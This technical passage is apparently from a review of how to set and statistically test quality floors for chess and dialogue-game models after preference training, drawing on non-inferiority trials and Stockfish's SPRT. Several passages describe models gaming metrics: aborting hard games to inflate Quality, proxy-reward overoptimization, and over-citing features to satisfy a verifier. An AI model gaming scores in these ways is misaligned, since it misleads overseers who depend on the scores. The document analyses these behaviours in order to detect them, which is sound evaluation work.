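Agreement with the engine's best move treats every other move as equally wrong, whether it is just as good or gives away the queen. One of the reasoning models that Kolasani and colleagues tested, o4-mini at medium effort, found Stockfish's best move only 19.5 percent of the time but blundered on just 4.2 percent of its moves. Treating sound moves and blunders alike is a serious drawback after preference training, which may be meant to replace one sound move with another. It helps to use a looser criterion. *Out-of-distribution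 Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) counts any of the engine's top few moves as correct, and the Buffalo notes have a version that also requires the move to lose no more than half a pawn.

Agreement with human moves measures how closely a model imitates people, not how well it plays. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the move a person of a given rating would play, rather than the best move. They trained nine versions of a network called Maia on games from different rating bands, and each predicted best for players near its own band. A model that matches weak players closely has to copy their mistakes. Strong players make fewer mistakes, but imitating them can still make a model weaker. When Badanin fine-tuned a chess model on grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's games, its agreement with Nakamura's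 moves rose from 54.0 to 57.2 percent, but its rating fell from 1890 to 1850.

Puzzles are positions with a known winning continuation, and the usual score is the share that the model solves. They are good at exposing a loss of tactical skill, but they leave out quiet positions, long plans and the awkward situations that a model creates by its own earlier errors. The solver also knows that a winning continuation exists. A model can do relatively well on puzzles and still fail to win games. C1 solves 48 percent of its chess problems, more than many larger language models, but won none of its 1,000 games.

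### Playing at all and playing well

All these measures depend on the model making legal moves, which language models often fail to do. A match score then mixes the ability to produce a legal move with the ability to choose a good one. Kolasani and colleagues had 29 language models without special reasoning training play an opponent that moved at random. On average, the models forfeited 72 percent of their games by failing to produce a valid action and were checkmated in 3 percent. In *ChessArena* (2025), where language models play one another, 31 percent of decisive games ended because a model gave no legal move, and 25 percent ended in checkmate.

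A preference-trained model whose match score drops may have become worse at either chess or the notation, and the two problems need different fixes. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of games completed without an illegal move separately from the results.

The benchmark *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) makes the same separation for dialogue games, such as describing a word to a partner without using certain other words. A program called the Game Master mediates between the players. It checks the form of each reply, asks again if the reply is invalid, and aborts the game after too many failures. Played is the percentage of games that the Game Master did not abort. Quality, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model did in those games. In the word-describing game, for example, Quality is 100 for a correct guess on the first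 attempt, 50 on the second, 33 on the third and 0 otherwise.

*clembench-2024* (2024) argues for tracking the two separately because a model inside a larger program must keep to the required format, however clever its answers are. The Game Master's checks are strict, so a harmless variation can abort a game, much as strict matching once made Yuan's model appear to have lost a skill it still had.

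The overall score, called the clemscore, multiplies two averages taken over the different kinds of game:

clemscore = (average Played / 100) × average Quality

*Acquire, Repair, Preserve* points out that a game the model never completes has no Quality score, so the second average excludes it. Average Quality therefore covers only completed games, and a model can raise it by aborting the hard ones.

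Suppose a benchmark has two games, A and B, with ten episodes each. The model plays all ten episodes of A and averages 90 points. In B, it scores 100 on one easy episode and 2 on each of nine hard ones. After training, it plays exactly as before except that it breaks the format in the nine hard episodes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Game A: Played / Quality | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 |
| Game B: Played / Quality | 100 / 11.8 | 10 / 100 |
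| Average Played | 100 | 55 |
| Average Quality | 50.9 | 95.0 |
| Clemscore | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Points per episode, counting aborted ones as 0 | 50.9 | 50.0 |

Quality nearly doubles, although the model has not improved at anything. The clemscore also rises, because it multiplies the averages of Played and Quality instead of averaging their products. Only Played and the points per episode show the loss.

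Real models have also scored well on Quality while leaving many games unfinished. In one variant of Wordle, a word-guessing game, Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that the model Falcon scored a perfect 100 for speed, which was the Quality measure, against 49 for GPT-4. But Falcon had completed only one game out of 30, while GPT-4 had completed all of them. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) applied DPO, using pairs of whole dialogues, to a 70-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on successful games. On new instances of the training games, Quality rose from 65.7 to 70.4 while Played fell from 81.6 to 52.4. The model would have passed a floor on Quality alone, even though it left nearly half its games unfinished. Its clemscore did fall, from 53.6 to 36.9, but clemscore can also miss a drop in Played. For the agent in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, clemscore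 on unfamiliar games rose from 3.7 to 7.9 even though Played slipped from 35.2 to 33.1.

The two measures also respond to different kinds of training. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) fine-tuned a small model on complete successful episodes, which raised Played from 29 to 86. Training on single turns then raised Quality from 53 to 64 and left Played almost unchanged.

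A Quality score of 100 is also not a realistic target. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who tried four of the games completed every episode but averaged 87 for Quality, with only 72 on Wordle.

### Opponents and playing conditions

A model's rating can vary by hundreds of points depending on the conditions it plays under, so the baseline and the newly trained model have to play under the same conditions, ideally those in which people will use the model.

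The choice of opponent matters because Elo reduces strength to one number, while players have particular weaknesses. In Badanin's matches against Stockfish, the chess network Otter had a rating of 2021, and a model that Badanin had trained only on games had a rating of 1890. Under the Elo formula, the lower-rated model should score 32 percent against Otter, but it scored 56 percent.

Playing against several opponents tests a model more broadly than playing against one. Frisoni and colleagues play 100 games against each of six Stockfish levels. Kolasani and colleagues also use several levels of an engine. They set the model's rating to the value of R at which its total expected score equals the points it actually won. With a single opponent, this gives the formula derived above.

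A rating also depends on the pool of opponents. Most games in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) were against other bots on Lichess, but when the largest network accepted only human opponents, its rating was significantly higher. Badanin quotes a Lichess rating of 2895 for that network but measured 2505 against Stockfish.

Engine opponents can change strength too. An engine with a fixed time per move searches fewer positions on a busy computer and so plays worse. Frisoni and colleagues avoid this by limiting Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move instead of a fixed time.

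The tester also has to choose how the model picks its moves. Greedy play always takes the most likely move, while sampling draws moves according to their probabilities. The squeezing effect described earlier can change the strength of a sampling model without changing its greedy play, so a greedy test may miss damage or improvement that users of a sampling model would notice. Greedy play also makes repeated games more likely. Badanin's matches between networks therefore start from a fixed set of openings, each played twice with the colours swapped.

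Tests differ in how they treat illegal moves. In the tests by Frisoni and colleagues, a model loses the game after one illegal move, while *VAM* allows three attempts. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a model forfeits only after more than five illegal moves in a row. Badanin's software offers the model only legal moves, so it can't be used to measure legality.

These rules can change the result greatly. Badanin also tested a version of Queen, a language model that explains its chess moves, and rated it 2354. Between 6 and 11 percent of its answers were missing or illegal, and the software replaced them with legal moves. If 6 percent of answers fail at random, a model completes a forty-move game without a failure only about 8 percent of the time. Under a rule of instant forfeit, it would lose almost every game of that length. The 2354 rating is the relevant one for a product that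 enforces legal moves, but it would not show a rise in illegal answers.

Search, which looks ahead through possible replies before choosing a move, can also compensate for a weak model. In Badanin's tests, searching three moves deep raised the small language model ChessLFM from 1687 to 2001 Elo, but each move took about 30 times as long. If the finished system uses search, the floor should apply to the model with search. Testing the model without search as well would show whether training had damaged the model itself.

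Finally, a model that takes instructions plays at a different strength under each one, as Badanin's ratings with and without a style request showed. Wording and layout matter even when the request is simply to play. Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation. A test with a single neutral prompt therefore doesn't cover much of what users will ask for.

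### Preference scores and judge models

Preference training already provides one score, the share of unseen pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred output than to the rejected one. The DPO loss optimizes almost exactly this, so the share should rise whether or not play improves. When Badanin extended DPO to 48 times as many games, the share rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while the model's rating without a style request went from 1797 to 1812, which is within the noise.

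A judge model's scores are often not independent of the preference training. Suppose the judge's score is Q + B, where Q is task quality and B is everything else it rewards, such as confident commentary or an attacking style. If preference training used labels from this judge and the score rises by 8 points, Q may have risen by 8, or B may have risen by 12 while Q fell by 4. Even if the judge ranked earlier models quite accurately, it may not rank this one as well, because the earlier models weren't trained to increase B. A second judge helps only if it has different biases, and two judges trained on similar human comparisons probably share many biases.

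As Horst and colleagues argue, feedback that a program computes from the game itself doesn't have the biases of a learned judge. Judges are still useful for other purposes. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), which introduced Queen, uses a language model to assess how fluent and coherent the explanations are, but measures playing strength with a rating. Huq and Madhyastha had a larger model grade some of their training examples, then scored the trained agent on the games.

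Game results can mislead in the same way if training or model selection relies on them. A model trained to beat one engine may learn that engine's quirks, and the best of many noisy runs will usually look better than it is. Badanin's main model, the best of about 70 runs, was rated 1817 in one set of 1,000 games and 1776 in a fresh set of 1,000.

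## Choosing the minimum

The minimum score is usually the old model's score minus a margin. A trainer could also base it on what users need, the point where a proxy score stops tracking real quality, or the smallest loss the test can detect. These four methods can give very different minimums for the same model, and only the first two account for how a loss would affect users.

### A tolerated loss or an absolute need

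Medical statisticians often set margins for non-inferiority trials, which test whether a cheaper or gentler treatment isn't much worse than the standard one. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking how much better the old treatment could be before the new one's other benefits no longer made up for the difference. For a chess model rated 1800, losing 25 Elo lowers the expected score by about 2.5 points per hundred games against an engine rated 2000, and by about 3.6 against an equal opponent. The owner can then judge whether better obedience to style requests is worth that loss. Axelsson also wants margins to match what a field counts as an improvement, so a trainer who would report a 25 Elo gain as progress can't treat a loss of that size as negligible.

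It also helps to know how much a stricter minimum would worsen other results. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) set a minimum on one reward while steering a language model's output, then varied it. Raising the minimum improved that reward and worsened the other, but the improvement levelled off at high settings. A trainer could measure a similar trade-off in pilot runs, as long as they fix the minimum before the main runs begin.

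None of this produces a margin automatically, and Axelsson finds no rule of thumb that works everywhere, so the choice takes judgement. Yuan's tolerance of five percentage points is one example. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98 percent stated a margin but only 45 percent justified it.

A margin is only as good as the old model. Suppose a chess site needs a practice partner that scores at least 50 percent against a bot rated 1700. A model rated 1800 could lose 100 Elo and still do the job, while a model rated 1680 is too weak even if training preserves its skill perfectly. If the owner cares about both the need and the loss, the floor is the higher of the two numbers:

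Q_min = max( user's need, Q_old − margin )

If the model must be rated at least 1700 and may lose at most 25 points in fine-tuning, the floor is 1775 when the old model is rated 1800 and 1700 when it is rated 1710.

An absolute minimum requires a scale with a fixed zero, which comparisons can't supply. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study how to train a language model for one group of people while guaranteeing another group a minimum average reward. They learn both rewards from pairwise comparisons. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes the average but none of the comparisons. If the minimum is instead a required gain over the old model, the constant cancels. Elo ratings have the same problem, since adding 100 points to every player changes no expected score. A minimum of "at least 1750" therefore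 means little until the trainer names the reference engine and its settings.

### Why chance level is too low

Beating chance level proves very little, because a useless model also reaches it. With five labels, for example, guessing at random is right 20 percent of the time.

One way to set the minimum comes from drug trials. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes a method, recommended by the US Food and Drug Administration, that requires a new treatment to keep a share of the standard treatment's benefit over placebo, typically at least half. Researchers estimate that benefit cautiously, using the lower end of its 95 percent interval. On Yuan's routing task, where chance takes the place of placebo, the model started at 93.75 percent, or 73.75 points above chance. Keeping half of that margin, and ignoring the uncertainty, gives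 a floor of about 57 percent. The trained model scored 63.6 percent, so it would have passed despite losing 30 points. In chess, random play scores almost nothing against an engine rated 2000, so the same rule would let a model that scores 24 percent fall to 12, a loss of about 146 Elo.

Regulators use this calculation only as an outer limit. The guidelines also call for determining the largest clinically acceptable loss and using the narrower of the two margins (Gladstone and Vach, 2014, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*).

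A very weak player is still useful for checking the test itself. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, warns about tests that can't tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. In an ordinary trial, a new treatment fails such a test because no benefit is found, but in a non-inferiority trial it may pass because no difference is found. The same could happen with C1, the language model that won none of its 1,000 games against Stockfish. A badly damaged copy would also score close to zero, so the match would show almost no loss.

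### The smallest loss a test can detect

A requirement of "no detectable loss" is easier to meet when the models play fewer games. For two models rated about 1800, the 95 percent interval on the difference in their ratings is around ±110 Elo if each plays 100 games, and under ±4 if each plays 100,000. It makes more sense to choose the largest acceptable loss first and then play enough games to detect a loss of that size.

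Gladstone and Vach suspect that some medical researchers set wide margins to avoid the cost of a huge trial. They collected the margins of 174 trials and simulated which treatments each trial would pass. Their middle scenario assumes that 69 percent of the new treatments entering the trials are worse than the old ones. In that scenario, a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56 percent chance of being worse. Some of these treatments would be only slightly worse, which a margin is meant to allow. But the trials with the widest margins removed hardly any of the worse treatments.

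### Proxy points

Measuring real quality can be expensive, so trainers often watch a cheaper proxy and hope to end training before it stops tracking quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its labels to serve as the proxy. They found that optimizing the proxy too far could lower the output's score from the first model.

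Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used this finding to choose thresholds. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward was based on how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other on whether the two had the same intent. As their measure of real quality, they averaged several other measures of wording and variety. They first trained agents on one reward at a time, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Quality rose, peaked and then fell as the reward kept rising. They called the reward's value at the peak the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, they also fitted a surface to quality as a function of both. Its highest point was not where the separate peaks had suggested.

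New agents were then trained to stay as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each reward to its proxy point. These agents ended with higher quality than agents trained on a fixed weighting of the rewards. Lowering the proxy points by 10 percent made quality level off too early, and raising them by 10 percent pushed the rewards past their useful range.

A proxy point limits the proxy score but doesn't set a minimum for quality, which may be below what users need even at its peak. Finding that peak also requires measuring real quality, a requirement that Moskovitz and colleagues list as a weakness of their approach.

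Later work has given the idea some theory. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that sample several outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. It proves, under certain assumptions, that as the number of samples grows, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. A single turning point is easy to search for, given some true scores. But if quality falls throughout, any optimization lowers it. That could well happen to a chess model whose style pairs contain no information about good moves, and the proxy point would then be wherever the model started.

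Experiments have given the idea less support. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, located the proxy point in several unrestrained runs and used the most cautious value. Their constraint held the proxy near that threshold, but true quality kept changing, so they doubt that a proxy alone can determine where to stop. They were comparing the method with one of their own, but the result is easy to believe because very different behaviour can earn the same proxy score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives the example of a model that had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. The proxy checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, so the model learned to cite too many, such as eight when three were enough. The proxy score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731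 to 0.667.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) instead recommends tracking how well the proxy agrees with quality on a fixed set of examples, and investigating when agreement weakens even if no score has crossed its threshold. This check can miss problems because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a model may exploit the proxy from the very beginning. For most games the check is unnecessary, since the trainer can simply run more matches.

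### Acceptance gates in Go programs

Programs that learn by playing themselves need a rule for when a new network replaces the old one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the rule for AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength without human games. Every 1,000 training steps produced a new candidate, which played 400 games against the best network so far. The candidate replaced that network only if it won more than 55 percent of the games, a threshold chosen "to avoid selecting on noise alone". The winner then generated the next training games and became the baseline for later candidates.

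KataGo, a Go program that needed far less computing power, had an easier gate. A new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one, a test that Wu (2020) called "fairly lightweight" in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

The next table compares these gates with a rule that tolerates a loss of about 25 Elo by requiring at least 186 wins in 400 games. It shows the chance of passing, in percent, assuming independent games without draws.

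| True change in strength (Elo) | AlphaGo Zero: over 220 of 400 | KataGo: at least 100 of 200 | Tolerant: at least 186 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | under 0.1 | 2 | 8 |
| −20 | under 0.1 | 23 | 62 |
| 0 | 2 | 53 | 93 |
| +20 | 18 | 81 | over 99 |
| +50 | 79 | 98 | over 99 |

AlphaGo Zero's gate turned away most candidates that were 20 Elo stronger. That did little harm, because the old network carried on and another candidate arrived 1,000 steps later. Preference training usually aims at behaviour rather than strength, so a rule that demands a clear win would reject 98 percent of models that had kept their skill exactly. A trainer who kept retrying until one passed would mostly be selecting for luck. The tolerant rule avoids this but lets through 8 percent of models that have lost 50 Elo, twice the margin. (Stockfish's developers also have to choose how much loss to allow, and the section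 on testing covers their bounds. The section on training and model selection describes a gate for dialogue games.)

### Fixed and rolling baselines

AlphaGo Zero could safely compare each candidate with the latest winner because a candidate had to win clearly to replace it. If a test instead tolerates a small loss, a rolling baseline lets losses accumulate. Suppose a model rated 1800 goes through ten rounds of preference training, each lowering its rating by 20 Elo, and the trainer compares each version with the one before. Every round passes if the allowed loss is 25 Elo, but the final model is rated 1600, and its score against an engine rated 2000 has fallen from 24 percent to 9. If the trainer had used the original model as a fixed baseline, the second round would have failed because the total loss had reached 40 Elo.

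Axelsson explains that if treatment B passes against A, and C passes against B, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin. Medical researchers call this biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drug trials, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled evidence for the original drug. The equivalent for a game-playing model is to keep a copy of the original and retest it alongside each candidate, because a rating recorded a year ago may not match today's engine and hardware. DPO's penalty on distance from the reference model won't prevent a cumulative decline if each round uses the previous round's output as its reference.

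If a later version is much stronger, the owner may reasonably want to raise the baseline to protect the gain. But the trainer should confirm the new rating in fresh games first. A baseline from the first set of games would have required later versions of Badanin's main model to match 41 points that disappeared in the second set.

### One floor or several

An average over conditions can also mask a large loss under one of them. If a model accepts ten style requests and loses 200 Elo under one and none under the others, its average loss is 20, which is within a margin of 25. Latham and Moharrami state that their guaranteed minimum applies to the average over prompts, not to each prompt. With a margin of 12 points on the average of Yuan's three tasks, the trained model would also have passed, despite the damage to routing.

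Separate floors for each condition catch such losses, but they also make it more likely that an undamaged model fails. If each of ten independent tests wrongly fails an undamaged model 5 percent of the time, the model fails at least one of them about 40 percent of the time. Each condition also needs its own games. A reasonable compromise is a narrow margin on the average and a wider one on each condition, with the widest for requests such as an all-out attack, where users expect to lose more often. If one condition matters far more than the rest, it should also have a narrow margin. For example, play with no requested style may matter most because most people never ask for one.

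### A calibration procedure

A trainer might set a floor for a chess model rated 1800 using its games against an engine set to 2000. This procedure is an illustration, not a published protocol.

Before training, the trainer declares a margin of 25 Elo, which puts the floor at 1775, and writes down the opponent, settings and prompts. The trainer also needs two checks to choose a cut-off, which is the largest measured drop that still counts as a pass.

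The first compares the old model with itself. The old model plays many games, say 20,000, and the trainer repeatedly draws two separate samples of the planned size from the results. Whenever one sample's rating falls further below the other's than the cut-off allows, the rule has raised a false alarm, because nothing about the model has changed.

The second check uses deliberately weakened copies of the model. The trainer can weaken a copy by making it play a random legal move on a small share of turns or by adding noise to its parameters. The trainer then measures each copy's loss of strength in long matches and adjusts the damage until one copy is 25 Elo weaker and another is 50 Elo weaker. The detection rate is how often the rule rejects each copy. For independent games without draws, the rates should be roughly as follows.

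| Games per model | Cut-off (Elo) | False alarms (%) | Detects a loss of 25 (%) | Detects a loss of 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 8 | 50 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 0.3 | 50 | over 99 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 14 | 95 | over 99 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.5 | 96 | over 99 |

The cut-off has to be stricter than the margin. If both were 25 Elo, the test would reject a model exactly at the floor only half the time, however many games it played, because the measured drop is as likely to come out below 25 as above it. With 4,000 games per model, a cut-off of 10 detects most losses of 25 but rejects one undamaged model in seven. With 10,000 games, a cut-off of 15 detects most losses of 25 and rejects few undamaged models. The trainer would then set the floor at 1775 and pass a new model only if it measures no more than 15 Elo below the old one over 10,000 games each.

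If 10,000 games are too many to run, the trainer can accept more false alarms or declare a wider margin before training, and should say that limited resources were the reason. Real rates may also differ from the table because draws reduce the noise and repeated games increase it, so it is worth running the checks rather than relying on the formula.

The weakened copies should resemble the damage the trainer fears. A copy that blunders at random is weaker under every prompt, but preference training may weaken the model under only a single style request. Adding a copy that plays badly only under that request would show whether the chosen floors can detect that kind of damage.

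## Testing whether the trained model is above the minimum

Once a trainer has set a minimum, they have to judge from a limited number of noisy games whether the new model meets it. Finding no significant difference between the new model's score and the old one's isn't enough, because the results may be as compatible with a large drop in playing strength as with no drop.

Suppose the old model scores 24 percent over 100 games against an engine and the new one scores 18 percent. The difference is not significant, because its 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 5. A 17-point loss would put the new model about 250 Elo below the old one.

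Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how often two different rules would accept a model that has lost too much quality. In their example, the model has lost 0.20 on a quality score, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error of the measurement is 0.10. A rule that rejects the model only if the data show a loss beyond the tolerance accepts it 56 percent of the time. A rule that accepts the model only if the data rule out such a loss accepts it 0.08 percent of the time.

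They also simulated a model tested on 32 categories with 512 examples each, with one category just beyond its tolerance. The first rule accepted the model in 99.7 percent of trials and the second in 2.6 percent. The first rule failed so often partly because it required stronger evidence of harm in each category to avoid false alarms across all 32.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

The second rule is a non-inferiority test. D is the new model's true quality minus the old one's, and m is the margin. The test starts from the hypothesis that the new model is unacceptably worse, D ≤ −m, and passes the model only if the results make that implausible. If the trainer accepts a 5 percent chance of passing a model exactly at the floor, the new model passes when the lower end of the 90 percent confidence interval for D is above −m. (A 90 percent interval leaves 5 percent on each side.) *Confidence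 Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a stricter level of 2.5 percent, which requires the lower end of a 95 percent interval.

An equivalence test also checks whether the new model is better by less than the margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against D ≤ −m and the other against D ≥ m. The model has to pass both, which it does when the whole 90 percent interval lies between −m and m.

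The next table applies these rules to four possible results with a margin of 25 Elo. A loss counts as significant here if the whole interval is below zero.

| Measured change (Elo) | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −60 to +40 | No | No | No |
| −12 | −20 to −4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | −15 to +15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| +20 | +5 to +35 | No | Yes | No |

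The first model fails without having been shown to be worse than before, while the second passes despite almost certainly having got worse. A quality floor needs only the non-inferiority test, because an improvement can't put a model below the minimum. An equivalence test would matter for a practice partner meant to stay at a particular level, since a model that gained 100 Elo might no longer suit its users. Yuan's tool-call result would have failed either test, because the lower end of its interval was beyond the tolerance.

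### How many games the test needs

The model passes when the measured change is above −m + z_α·SE, where SE is the standard error of the change and z_α is 1.645 for a 5 percent test. Suppose the true change is zero. The measured change then clears that line with 80 percent probability if the line is 0.84 standard errors below zero, so m = (1.645 + 0.84)·SE. The 80 percent is the test's power, and 0.84 is the corresponding z_β. Since SE = sd/√n, solving for n gives

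n = ( (z_α + z_β) × sd / margin )²

If a model scores 24 percent with no draws, the standard deviation of one game's result is √(0.24 × 0.76), or 0.427. The trainer compares two such models, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.604. At about 9.5 Elo per percentage point, a margin of 25 Elo is a score difference of 0.0263, and the formula gives about 3,300 games for each model. A margin of 50 Elo needs about 820, because doubling the margin cuts the number of games to a quarter.

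These figures treat the rating curve as a straight line. The curve is a little flatter below 24 percent, so losing 25 Elo lowers the score slightly less than a straight line would, and the exact conversion gives about 3,530 and 960 games. Draws would reduce the number of games needed by about a third if they were as common as in the match Badanin's pretrained chess model played.

The assumption of no true loss matters much more. If preference training has lowered the model's true rating by 10 Elo, the model is still within a margin of 25 but only 15 Elo above the minimum. The test would then need about 9,100 games per model to pass it 80 percent of the time. A trainer who expects a small loss should therefore allow for it when choosing the number of games, because otherwise a model that meets the floor will often fail.

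Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the same formula to plan equivalence tests and describes them as having 80 percent power. The formula does give 80 percent power for a one-sided test, but only 60 percent for TOST when there is no true difference. With z_β = 0.84, each of the two tests in TOST fails 20 percent of the time, and at these sample sizes they can't both fail on the same data, so TOST fails 40 percent of the time. For TOST to have 80 percent power, each test can fail only 10 percent of the time, which requires z_β = 1.28 and about 39 percent more items. The chess example would then need about 4,500 games per model rather than 3,300. Singh's sample sizes are therefore too small for the equivalence claims they were meant for, but about right for testing a floor, which needs only a one-sided test.

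### Churn and paired tests

Singh studied compression, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits so that it costs less to run. Developers often say that a compressed model is as good as the original. Singh audited 17 such claims, 16 of which met the study's criteria. None of the 16 came with a margin stated in advance or the item-by-item results needed to check the claim. Five came with too little information for a numerical assessment. Ten of the other eleven were based on evaluations large enough for a margin of two percentage points by Singh's formula, so small samples were a less common problem than the lack of a margin stated in advance.

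The study also compares the answers of compressed and original models across 1,707 model-task pairs. It measures churn, the share of test items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The median churn was 12 percent, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 of the comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. On one set of 198 geography questions, each model got 34 questions right that the other got wrong.

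Fine-tuning can also change many individual answers while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned language models on medical or legal questions and then tested them on other subjects. Accuracy on those subjects changed by at most 1.3 points, but 7 to 13 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. Models they trained with DPO also changed answers outside the intended subject at several times the rate expected from numerical noise.

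Some churn occurs even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same model twice with the same settings, and 1.3 percent of the items switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the software that runs the model raised this to as much as 2.8 percent. Small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. The noise is larger when a model samples its answers. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to predict which problems they could solve. The set of problems the models could solve changed by 4.5 percent, less than the roughly 5.4 percent that repeated sampling alone would have produced. Before interpreting churn, a trainer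 should measure how much the old model's results vary between repeated runs.

Churn also determines how many items a test needs, if both models answer the same ones. Only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference between their scores, so when the average change is small, the variance of the difference per item is almost exactly the churn. If the models answered separate sets of items, the variance would be 2p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy.

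If two chess models each solve half of their puzzles and differ on 10 percent of them, the variance is 0.10 when they get the same puzzles and 0.50 when they get different ones. With a margin of two percentage points, the one-sided test needs about 1,550 shared puzzles, or about 7,700 separate puzzles for each model. A harder test can need fewer items. By Singh's figures, the general-knowledge test MMLU needs 2,164 items at this margin, while the harder science test GPQA needs 749 because compression causes less churn on it.

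Kübler and colleagues use this fact to detect damage. They take only the items that switched and test whether significantly more than half went from right to wrong. When they compressed the working memory of an eight-billion-parameter model, its accuracy over about 25,000 items fell by 0.79 points, with a standard error of 0.19, so the loss was real beyond reasonable doubt. But the one-sided upper limit on the loss is 0.79 + 1.645 × 0.19, or 1.1 points, so the model would pass a floor with a margin of two points. Another compressed version of the same model had nearly as much churn, 8.7 percent compared with 9.0, and no loss of accuracy. High churn is therefore a reason to test more items, but not in itself a sign of lost skill.

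They also suggest saving time by dropping items that never switch between right and wrong. They ran the unchanged model ten times with some randomness and removed the items it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a benchmark while keeping most of the items that later switched under compression. Dropping items is riskier after preference training, which can destroy a skill the old model had always shown. Such a loss would appear in the items the old model always got right, which this method removes.

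Balachandran (2026) notes in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that if two models give the same answer on all but 1 percent of items, their accuracies can't differ by more than one percentage point, and that this can be known without knowing the right answers. For chess, a trainer could collect both models' moves in a large set of positions and have the engine analyse only the positions where the moves differ. But preference training for style is supposed to change many moves, so the disagreement rate alone will rarely be low enough to show that the trained model is above the minimum.

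Whole games are harder to pair than puzzles, because two games from the same opening have little in common once the models choose different moves. A direct match between the old and new models takes fewer games than testing each against an engine. If there are no draws, about 1,200 games are enough for a margin of 25 Elo at 80 percent power, compared with 6,600 against an engine (3,300 for each model). However, a result against one opponent may not hold against others, as Badanin's match against Otter showed.

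### The sequential test used for Stockfish

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish have a similar problem whenever they simplify its code. The change mustn't make the engine noticeably weaker, though it isn't meant to make it stronger. Their testing system, Fishtest, plays the new version against the old one and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the change.

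Repeatedly applying a test designed for a fixed sample size, and stopping at the first favourable result, raises the test's error rate, as *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) explains. Each time the trainer checks the results, a model exactly at the floor has another chance to pass because of a lucky streak. With unlimited games and unlimited checks, it would eventually pass.

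Fishtest uses a version of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which allows results to be checked continuously. The test compares two hypotheses about the change in strength. For code simplifications, these are a loss of 1.75 and a gain of 0.25 in normalized Elo, a scale that divides the difference in score by the standard deviation of a game's result. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, using this scale makes the expected length of a test depend only on those two values, not on how often games are drawn or which openings the engines play. For evenly matched players who never draw, normalized Elo is the same as ordinary Elo.

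As results come in, the software updates the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln( probability of the results if the change is +0.25 / probability of the results if it is −1.75 )

Without draws, the new version would win 50.036 percent of its games under the first hypothesis and 49.748 percent under the second. Each win therefore adds ln(0.50036/0.49748), or about 0.00577, to the ratio, and each loss takes away about 0.00574.

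The change passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These limits come from allowing a 5 percent error rate under each hypothesis, since ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. At the upper limit, the results are 19 times as probable under a gain of 0.25 as under a loss of 1.75.

Because a win adds slightly more than a loss takes away, an exactly even score also passes in the end, after about 237,000 games without draws. An even score is closer to a gain of 0.25 than to a loss of 1.75. What matters is which side of the midpoint, −0.75, the measured change is on. For small differences, the ratio after N games is approximately

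LLR ≈ N × (e₁ − e₀) × ( ê − (e₀ + e₁)/2 ) / 347.4²

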